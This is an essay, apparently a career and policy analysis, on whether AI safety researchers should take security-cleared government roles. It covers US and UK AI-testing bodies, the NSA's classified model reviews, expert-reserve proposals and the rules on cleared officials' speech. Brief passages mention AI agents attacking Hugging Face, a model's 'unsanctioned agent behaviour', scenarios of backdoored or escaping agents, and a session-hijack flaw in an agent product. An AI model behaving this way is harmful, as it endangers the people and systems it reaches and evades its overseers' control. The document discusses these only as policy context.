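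The letter and the companies' endorsements showed that many people building the technology were concerned, but the government did not act on the request. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and several other company heads backed him. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that a company that thought its technology unsafe could simply stop, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). David Sacks, another Trump adviser, called the fears overblown. Trump described "a sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*.

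On 29 September Trump promised never to stifle AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration published the order and accord that day, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel is a form of international cooperation on AI safety, but it doesn't give anyone the means to control the pace of development. Trump said he had not wanted to do anything because America was leading.

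### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Few researchers in any job will ever reach that many people.

Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Solender (2026) lists several proposals in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, including a "kill switch" for AI systems, a ban on superintelligence and a select committee on AI. But Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

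Some coverage credits the resignation with too much. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that it united three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. But one of them, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, had said in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's posts, too soon for the posts to have caused its passage.

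Later in September, Trump announced a new force to coordinate responses to out-of-control AI. Public alarm may have contributed, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July may have too, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

The clearest result for Coxon himself was access to lawmakers. On 5 October he testified at a New York City Council hearing at the speaker's request, and Kokotajlo testified remotely. The council was considering bills that would reward whistleblowers with a share of fines and require outside checks on some AI systems, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Coxon's resignation may still lead to new laws, in New York or in the next Congress, but a month later it had brought far more attention than policy change.

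Journalists and politicians listened to Coxon and the letter's signatories because they worked, or had just worked, at the companies building the technology. Most people outside government lack that advantage, so a researcher who turns down a cleared role for a university or think tank can't count on the same audience.

Staff at AI companies can also change decisions without going public. At the end of September, OpenAI delayed its latest model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. For someone who decides against a cleared role but wants both influence over advanced models and a public voice, an uncleared job at an AI company may be better than independent commentary. They would have to accept the company's confidentiality rules and the complicity that made Coxon leave.

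## What career advisers recommend, and arrangements between inside and outside

Several organisations help people concerned about AI risk move into policy. They mostly encourage government work, although they have doubts about some agencies. They give detailed advice on qualifying for a clearance but say little about how holding one affects what a person can say in public. Researchers can also look for arrangements that give them some access and leave them some freedom to speak publicly.

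### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to be the world's most important regulator of AI, and thinks people well suited to government may have the most impact there. Its main argument is that good ideas are often easier to find than people who can put them into practice by working through disputes between agencies and drafting rules that hold up. For example, Congress passed major laws on the opioid crisis in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly dealt with prescriptions. Illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. An AI law could similarly fail to address the main cause of harm.

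People can do much of this work without access to classified information, so the argument, like Matheny's talk, supports government jobs in general more than ones that require a clearance.

80,000 Hours also thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other jobs in AI governance. Bad policies are hard to reverse, and most of a safety researcher's colleagues will have other priorities. An official might make AI safety look like one party's cause, hold back technology that would have done a lot of good, or give the false impression that someone is managing the risks.

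80,000 Hours has recommended few jobs at the Defense Department because it sees significant potential for harm there. It also generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, since reaching a senior position usually takes a long time. Matheny was more positive about junior officials. 80,000 Hours agrees that junior people can make a big difference when decision-makers defer to them, but it prefers other routes into government, such as working as congressional staff or joining the civil service later with an established reputation.

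A junior cleared post at the Defense Department meets neither criterion. 80,000 Hours lists the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies as relevant to AI policy, but it counts White House jobs among the hardest to get. Someone who followed this advice would probably not start their career in a cleared role, and would have several years to publish first.

80,000 Hours' advice on clearances mostly explains who can get one. It warns that current illegal drug use, including marijuana use in states that allow it, will generally disqualify an applicant, and that past use can complicate an application. An older profile from around 2021, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, said readers would ideally be US citizens without an "unconventional past" that could cause problems in politically sensitive roles.

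That phrase could cover anything from an arrest to a provocative blog. Because it referred to politically sensitive roles, it may have been meant as a warning more about embarrassing an employer than about failing a background investigation. The current guide lists drug use as a problem for clearances and party ties as a problem for political jobs, but it doesn't list past writing as a problem for either.

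80,000 Hours makes a fuller case for defence and intelligence work in *AI safety in national security*, a more recent career review. Government spending influences what AI companies build, so officials can push for specific safety features. Few people in national security understand the full range of AI risks. But a safety researcher may have no colleagues who share their main motivation. They also need to be comfortable working alongside the military and serving US interests specifically. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk for the whole world may find serving US interests harder to accept than the background investigation.

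### Becoming known while staying eligible

80,000 Hours advises people who want to enter policy to become known for it, partly by writing online about AI. TechCongress (2025), which places technologists in Congress, published similar advice from a former intern, who recommended writing "early and often".

Advisers also want people to avoid anything that could later count against them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has spent years helping technology experts enter government, according to Horizon Launchpad's *How to shape policy from outside government*. It has guides to security clearances and to publishing in policy outlets. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Policy Career Guides* lists the audio version of the clearance guide at just under 27 minutes. About 15 of those minutes cover what can disqualify an applicant and how to reduce the problem.

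Horizon's *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* gives the same caution about party ties as 80,000 Hours, but adds that campaign work and donations can help a career.

Under the adjudicative guidelines for clearances, an opinion is not a problem in itself, so the two kinds of advice conflict less here than they might seem to. A technical paper on testing AI models is unlikely to hurt an applicant and may be why an agency wants them. Publicly attacking an administration is riskier for someone who hopes to become its political appointee.

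The greater difficulty comes after hiring, when a cleared job can restrict the public writing that made the person attractive to employers. These advisers recommend such writing mainly as a way to get a job. 80,000 Hours also tells people to become more visible once they are in government, but most of its suggestions are about becoming visible to other officials, for example by commenting on draft reports and getting invited to important meetings.

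80,000 Hours comes closest to weighing the loss of freedom to speak publicly. The summary of its national security review lists limits on "personal expression" as a drawback, along with having to live near Washington, but does not compare these limits with the value of access.

80,000 Hours also puts a high value on speaking out. Rob Wiblin, who presents many of its podcasts, calls putting pressure on AI companies an underrated career. He wants more investigators, campaigners and experts who can explain the facts to journalists and politicians, and thinks past efforts have achieved impressive results for the work involved. If he is right, a researcher with a large audience gives up something valuable by taking a cleared job. Most people early in their careers have a small audience and would lose much less, so an adviser should ask how large someone's audience is before recommending a cleared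 job.

### Ways to combine access with public work

The main arrangements differ in when the researcher gets access and who can restrict what they say.

| Arrangement | What the researcher keeps | What they give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing first, entering later | A full public voice until they enter | Early access, and perhaps a chance to influence an urgent decision |
| A fixed term in government | Experience and some public voice afterwards | Most public criticism during the term, and some freedom to publish after it |
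| A research centre such as RAND | Unclassified publishing and contact with officials | Authority to decide, and some choice of topics |
| Part-time cleared advice | Their main job and most of their public voice | Authority to decide, and freedom to discuss the classified work |
| A cleared job at an AI company or safety nonprofit | Direct work on advanced models | Freedom from two sets of confidentiality rules |
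| A reserve of vetted experts | Their ordinary job and public voice between crises | Privacy, and influence over most routine decisions |

Publishing first fits 80,000 Hours' advice to avoid the bottom of the civil service. But opportunities to change policy can open and close quickly, and a researcher who waits may miss them. Outside research is also not always good preparation, since a researcher could spend five years becoming well known among AI safety researchers without learning how an agency writes a rule. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers not to specialise narrowly in AI at the expense of professional networks and general policy skills.

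A researcher could also serve a fixed term in government, such as the two or five years Matheny suggested, and then work outside it. Julian Gewirtz, a historian, was senior director for China and Taiwan affairs at the National Security Council under President Biden. He has since discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast what might persuade Beijing to take AI risk seriously and where a US–China agreement could start. His experience probably gives his views more weight than those of a historian who had never worked in government, although a former official's information becomes dated over time.

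### Research centres and outside advisers

Federally funded research and development centres are organisations outside government that do research for federal agencies, usually over many years. RAND is the best-known organisation doing this work. According to 80,000 Hours, people often move between such organisations and government throughout their careers, for example when their party is out of power.

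A safety researcher at RAND can publish unclassified work, but the agency that pays for a study strongly influences its subject, and an official decides whether to act on the findings. A research centre is probably the best place to start for a US citizen who is unsure about cleared work, because they can find out how much of the useful work is classified before committing to a cleared role.

JASON, a more selective arrangement, is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government since 1960. Members hold clearances, study problems for agencies mainly over the summer, and then return to their universities. They can still speak publicly about unclassified matters. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime member, publicly opposed weapons programmes while advising the government.

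JASON's existing members choose new ones, so this route is mostly for eminent scientists. A group of outside scientists with clearances may also include no one who takes AI risk seriously. In a 2017 study of AI for the Defense Department, JASON reported that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. A member who worked on AI safety could have challenged that passage before the study reached officials.

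### Cleared staff at companies and nonprofits

When OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply models for classified military use, it said that safety researchers with clearances would stay involved. Researchers in this position can see how a model behaves and also learn something about how the military uses it. Few government officials or independent researchers can do both. Cleared researchers at a company may also be able to get it to fix a problem without first persuading an agency.

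However, they have to follow their employer's confidentiality rules as well as the government's. Wiblin claims that Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising Google, and that OpenAI fired three safety researchers on weak or nonexistent evidence. Other employers may be more tolerant, but a researcher considering such a job should read the employment contract as carefully as the government's nondisclosure agreement.

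Safety nonprofits could also employ cleared staff if a government contract required it. A METR investigation gives some idea of what they could then publish. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to data that almost nobody outside the company had seen. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, but Anthropic redacted much of the report.

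METR could therefore tell the public its main finding, but readers can't check all the evidence. A nonprofit that tested classified systems would face a similar problem, except that the government would decide what to remove, and the nonprofit might not be able to publish even its main finding.

### A reserve of vetted experts

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. It found that the government employed too few AI security specialists and could not hire and clear outsiders fast enough. In a crisis, it could need them within days or weeks, but even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a high-level clearance can take longer.

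LawAI thinks a national security crisis in which AI plays a decisive role could plausibly happen within two to five years. Its seven scenarios include a hostile group using a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks, someone triggering a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, and an AI agent escaping its constraints and spreading across networks. CAISI and the national laboratories have some of the necessary expertise, but their teams are small and overstretched. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and others work at universities and nonprofits.

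LawAI argues that hiring these people permanently would not solve the problem. Keeping hundreds of specialists at salaries competitive with the private sector would cost too much and probably exceed federal pay limits. AI also changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge usually work where people are building it. This is a serious argument against a long government career for a technical researcher, who could gradually lose the expertise that made them useful.

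LawAI identified three promising ways to bring in outside experts, each with a significant limit:

- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let an agency borrow someone from another employer and share the cost, but they exclude people from for-profit companies.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** can bring in people from companies, but the appointees may not do work that regular agency employees already do.
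- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work but have no way to share costs with the person's employer. An expert from an AI company could face a large pay cut.

Recruitment faces difficulties beyond the hiring route. Citizenship requirements for clearances exclude many AI experts living in the United States, and the drug rules may put off others, especially in Silicon Valley. People with shares or stock options may not want to sell them to meet conflict-of-interest rules for a few weeks of government work. Hiring managers often can't judge technical candidates quickly, and agencies might compete for the same people. Employers may refuse to lend staff during a crisis, when the company needs them most.

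LawAI made six proposals:

1. Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, including their clearances.
2. The government should create a national AI reserve corps of experts whom it has vetted and cleared in advance.
3. Agencies should add crisis clauses to contracts with outside organisations, and pay some experts a retainer so that they can start immediately.
4. Congress or the Office of Personnel Management should create a special hiring route for AI security experts in a crisis. Congress could instead open Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.
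5. Agencies should clear experts faster by hiring more investigators, accepting one another's decisions and using more interim clearances. They should also consider shorter time limits on past drug use, or more waivers.
6. Agencies should employ recruiters who understand AI, with money from Congress to pay for them.

The reserve corps is the most ambitious proposal and, according to LawAI, possibly the only one that could meet the need by itself. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs, train together regularly and serve for short periods as special government employees, a legal category for temporary staff. They would get pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. LawAI suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

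LawAI's findings support the claim that a researcher needs a clearance before a crisis starts. They also suggest that a researcher could be ready without a permanent government job if the government created the corps. Until it does, this option is unavailable, and planning a career around it would be risky.

Even a well-run corps would give its members limited influence. Officials could decline to call up anyone whose views they disliked. Reservists would also arrive after others had set the budgets and written the rules. LawAI designed the corps to respond to crises rather than prevent them.

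### Dividing the work

The variety of arrangements suggests that the field could have people in all of them, each where they are most useful. Outsiders could develop proposals and build public support, while insiders could put the proposals into practice when an opportunity came. Wiblin expects the response to the next serious AI incident to depend on the ideas already available, so people need to work them out in public beforehand, with someone in government who knows how to use them.

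People also differ in what they would gain and lose. A US citizen who enjoys working in institutions and has few readers gives up little by taking a cleared role, while a well-known critic gives up a lot. If the work is divided this way, which safety researchers should seek cleared roles matters more than whether they should in general.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody assigns the roles. The number of AI safety researchers with clearances does not appear to be public, so it is hard to know whether the field needs more. Many people also hear the same advice. 80,000 Hours has more than a million visitors a year and says thousands of people have changed careers because of its work. If it became much more enthusiastic about national security jobs, many readers might apply at once, even if groups outside government needed them more.

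Some of those groups seem to need people. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at the funder Coefficient Giving, says that many new organisations that would test models and investigate incidents could get substantial funding, but that too few people are willing to start them. Secrecy makes it harder to find the right balance. An official who learns from a classified report that an outside group's proposal won't work may be unable to tell the group why.

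Researchers can also easily use the argument to justify the role they already wanted, whether as a public critic or a discreet official. They can guard against this by asking people in several positions which specific jobs they are struggling to fill. Advisers who talk to many candidates can help with that, but they can't make a candidate take a job or an agency offer one.

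## How much cleared and government staff have shaped AI decisions

Whether a cleared role is worth its drawbacks depends first on whether staff inside government change anything, and the public evidence can't settle that. In a few cases government testers got a company to fix a product or prompted official advice, but the details are public mainly because the work was unclassified. Very little is known about what cleared staff have achieved, and in 2026 the US government classified much of its AI testing.

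### What would count as influence

A government employee has influence if something important turns out differently because they were there. They might persuade a superior to change a decision, run a test that nobody else would have run, or get part of an order redrafted. Attending the meeting isn't enough, and neither is a good outcome if a colleague would have given the same advice.

Any official's influence on AI decisions is hard to establish, and secrecy makes it much harder. Suppose a cleared analyst convinces the National Security Agency (NSA) that a new model is more dangerous than its developer claims, and the developer quietly delays the release by three weeks to fix it. The public sees only a new model, just as it would if the analyst had failed, and may never learn that the company had planned an earlier date.

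The information that does become public is a skewed sample. Agencies like to announce successes, and people who lose an internal fight have a reason to talk to journalists, while good routine advice rarely makes the news. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, two former officials described recent changes at CAISI but stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

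The influence of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office is similarly hard to judge. The office used to publish annual reports on faults in new weapons, which let outsiders look for signs that the military had fixed them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to post the reports online. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. But the office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The public would struggle to tell whether the remaining staff are regularly catching dangerous faults or being ignored.

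### The US centre from 2023 to 2025

CAISI offers some of the best American evidence because it was a civilian office that published results until June 2026. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST held the institute's first workshop in November 2023. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the institute's mission as advancing the science of AI safety together with companies, academics and civil society.

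Being able to take part in the institute's work did not mean outsiders could set its direction. Oduro went to that workshop and asked for civil society's concerns, such as bias, to be on every working group's agenda. The organisers did not do this, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The institute also led a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national security risks.

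In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and narrowed its mission. It was to concentrate on security, compare American models with foreign ones, and resist foreign rules the administration considered burdensome. That autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff could keep testing models under the new administration but had to accept its priorities.

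One of the clearest cases of influence is from 2025. OpenAI said in September that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product, since OpenAI confirmed the change. But OpenAI had a reason to advertise its cooperation, and someone else might have found the flaws later. More importantly for a researcher considering a clearance, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the testers needed classified information.

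### How CAISI lost its public role

The centre had a much worse year in 2026. In April the White House forced out its new director within days. In May officials told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

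One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model testing, and the order was a win for them. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

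CAISI also had allies in industry and Congress. OpenAI discussed the centre's importance with administration officials and publicly called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. In late June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee had advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. In August, members of Congress started asking why the centre's reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed by early November.

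The leadership also kept changing. After Chris Fall resigned as director in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre's new name, CAISSI, fits Executive Order 14434, which told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

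CAISI was still testing models internally in June, so its staff may have kept some influence that outsiders can't see, but they did not have enough to protect their right to publish. The pre-release testing they had done since the Biden administration did become the President's policy. They may deserve some credit for that, although alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model is a more obvious explanation.

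### The June order and the confidential framework

Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The one he signed in June, Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified assessment of what models can do in cyberattacks. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

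1. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests and a classified threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model".
3. Officials ask the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The administration finished the confidential framework by the beginning of August, CBS News reported. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor the government have to release the results or say whether a company took part. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta.

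OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive". That could mean that government staff found a serious problem and OpenAI fixed it, or only that the meetings went well.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't rely on AI companies for money, already work with the agencies concerned, and have secure facilities. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but it would give safety researchers at these centres a defined role without requiring them to join an agency.

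The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the testing arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August, when the White House was working with companies on other secret safety measures.

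Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which techniques worked. But it could name the participating companies, publish the criteria for trusted partners, and report how many models it had asked developers to change without revealing any test questions.

A joint statement in December suggests how little outsiders can expect to learn about the influence of government experts. The NSA and two other agencies said that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, and that they had assessed the problem with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The statement did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Government experts may have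 done excellent work, but outsiders can't check the conclusion or find out whether an individual expert changed it.

Both sides of the career debate can cite the framework. People who favour cleared roles can argue that a small group of officials now decides which models count as dangerous, and that no one without a clearance can join the group or read the tests. Sceptics can reply that there is no public evidence that the reviews have changed a model. The framework makes joining the group more valuable if its members listen to technical staff, but the public cannot find out whether they do.

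### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI reports informally to the White House. Critics see this as politicisation that could affect decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while others think it could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

The optimistic reading is plausible because the centre is small, with an annual budget about one-eighth of the British institute's, and was losing influence to the security agencies. A tester who finds something alarming may do more good by telling the White House directly than by reporting through the Commerce Department.

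But direct contact with the White House also makes it easier for political staff to soften an embarrassing result, and without public reports, nobody outside could notice. Because the arrangement is informal, there may also be no written rule about who can change a finding. By early November, the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing, despite the new connections.

The purpose of government testing has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what role it would play once AI companies had their own monitoring teams and outside auditors. One argument for it is that companies can limit the access of evaluators they hire or stop working with them. But the government's tests are voluntary, so companies can decline those too.

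The Super Intelligence Force now makes some of the decisions about coordinating federal AI policy. Intelligence director Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four leaders came from AI safety research. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks such appointments turn model safety into a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

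The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the 120 days began when Trump announced the force in early October, the report is due around the start of February 2027. If published, the report would show whether the force takes loss of control seriously. It probably wouldn't show which staff members had argued for that, or what they had tried and failed to include.

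### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI still publishes results for named models, so its influence is easier to trace. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

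It also described the test's weaknesses. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no human defenders and had a narrow goal. The testers had also made a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than intended. An outside expert could use these details to argue that the result was less alarming than it sounded.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, published a post alongside the report. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He added that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

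Readers can follow this case from the test to the official advice, which is rarely possible with classified work, but they can't tell how many organisations changed their defences. The NCSC might have given similar advice anyway, because AI-assisted attacks had recently hit several governments, including a British department.

### Losing and regaining access

UK AISI's work depends on companies voluntarily giving it their models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

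Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Politico sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

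The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph. The newspaper credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported. If that is right, someone in government changed an important AI decision, but he was a minister using diplomatic contacts. The institute's technical reputation may have helped him make the case, though it had not been enough to prevent the restriction.

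Voluntary access could also discourage blunt reporting, since a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. UK AISI did publish an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier Mythos model. No public evidence links that account to Anthropic's decision in September.

### Evidence from people who have left

Former staff could provide some of the missing evidence, but few safety researchers have given detailed first-hand accounts of what they changed inside government. Speaking to the Guardian in October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, warned that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models and that superintelligent AI might emerge within 12 months (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

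Irving's warning shows that a senior government scientist can speak bluntly after leaving. His former job probably also won him more attention. But he was describing the danger, and he didn't say which decisions he had influenced at the institute.

A researcher with an offer can try to get better evidence about the particular office by asking former staff whether anyone there could delay a release, who received their findings, and what happened the last time a test went badly. Some answers will be classified, but former staff can usually still say whether they would take the job again.

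Congress may soon uncover more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and promised to investigate AI companies and the government's own use of AI. From January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and officials. They could ask who ended CAISI's public reports and whether the confidential reviews ever changed a model, although they might have to hear some answers in closed session.

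## What clearance holders can say, and what secrecy does to judgement

Supporters and opponents of cleared roles also disagree about how much harm secrecy does. The law restricts less than many researchers might fear, since a former official can still argue in public that AI could take control from people. But officials can also stay quiet about things that aren't secret because of pressure from employers or their own ambition, and some former insiders say that access to secrets makes people worse at learning from those without it.

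### Four restraints on speech

Clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF-312), which *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, describes as legally binding. Signers promise not to disclose classified information without authorisation, and the promise lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing. Those who break it can lose their clearance and job, and are sometimes prosecuted. The agreement covers information rather than subjects or opinions, so someone who has read secret reports on AI can still write about AI. Signers who aren't sure whether a fact is classified must ask before disclosing it.

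Prepublication review is the duty to submit certain writing to the government for approval before publishing it. The CIA and some other agencies require this further promise, which is also in the standard agreement for SCI, and it usually lasts for life too. In the leading case, *Snepp v. United States* (1980), former CIA officer Frank Snepp had published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained nothing classified. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled that he had broken his duty and awarded the government his profits, which already included about $60,000 in advances. Three justices dissented, arguing that Snepp had not harmed the confidentiality that the agreement was meant to protect. If an author refuses to make a deletion, however, the agency has to ask a court to block publication.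 A later Justice Department opinion on another agency's broad review rules concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce them, especially against information already disclosed or the personal opinions of people without regular access to secrets. The point about opinions may not help intelligence analysts, who do have regular access.

Employers can also restrict what current staff say. An official may need permission to publish an article or talk to a journalist, even about unclassified matters. In *Snepp*, the Court said the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees without any signed agreement. These rules mostly end with the job, and they are looser for part-time advisers. The interviewee in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* said these advisers had much less obligation than full-time staff, although people still considered it bad taste for them to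 join a public debate. He thought full-time staff who wanted to fight a policy should quit.

Self-censorship isn't required by law and has no fixed end. Officials who want a promotion, or former officials who hope to return, may avoid saying things they are free to say. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971. In an interview on the National Security Archive website, he said insiders feared for their careers and for the clearances their jobs depended on. He also said many had spent a lifetime showing that they could keep secrets, and being trusted had become part of their identity. Nobody seems to have measured how common self-censorship is, but it may restrict discussion of AI takeover more than the law does, because most arguments about takeover are already public.

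### What a former analyst could put in a blog post

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency studied foreign AI programmes, had access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and promised to submit future writing about that work for review. After leaving, they want to publish a blog post on the risk of AI takeover. The table sorts six invented sentences by when the analyst could probably publish them.

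| Sentence | When | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Training can give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend." | At once | It is a technical claim based on public research |
| "I put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 15%." | At once if based only on public evidence, otherwise after review | The estimate might reflect what the analyst learned at work |
| "Few of my colleagues at the agency took this risk seriously." | After review | It describes the agency, even if it reveals no secret |
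| "You would be more worried if you had read what I read." | After review, if at all | It hints at the contents of classified reports |
| "The newspaper story about the stolen model is accurate." | Never, if the story relies on a leak of classified information | A leak does not declassify anything, and the analyst would be confirming it |
| "Intelligence reports put one Chinese laboratory six months behind." | Never | It discloses classified information directly |

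"Never" here means until the government declassifies the information. Agencies have different rules, and a cautious author might submit the whole post for review. This can take weeks or longer, which makes it hard to respond to the news.

The analyst could still publish most of the general case for worrying about AI takeover, but not the evidence that only an insider could add. Readers would not know whether the 15% estimate was based on secret reports or published papers.

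### Lawful ways to report a concern

An official who discovers something dangerous can report it without going public. SF-312 preserves the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking within an agency. Intelligence staff and contractors can report an "urgent concern" under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which sets out these steps:

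1. The employee takes the complaint to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

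The definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses, violations of the law and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A researcher's complaint that officials had hidden a failed safety test from Congress would probably qualify, but a complaint that a lawful AI programme was moving too fast probably would not. Someone worried about AI takeover may be more likely to have the second kind of complaint.

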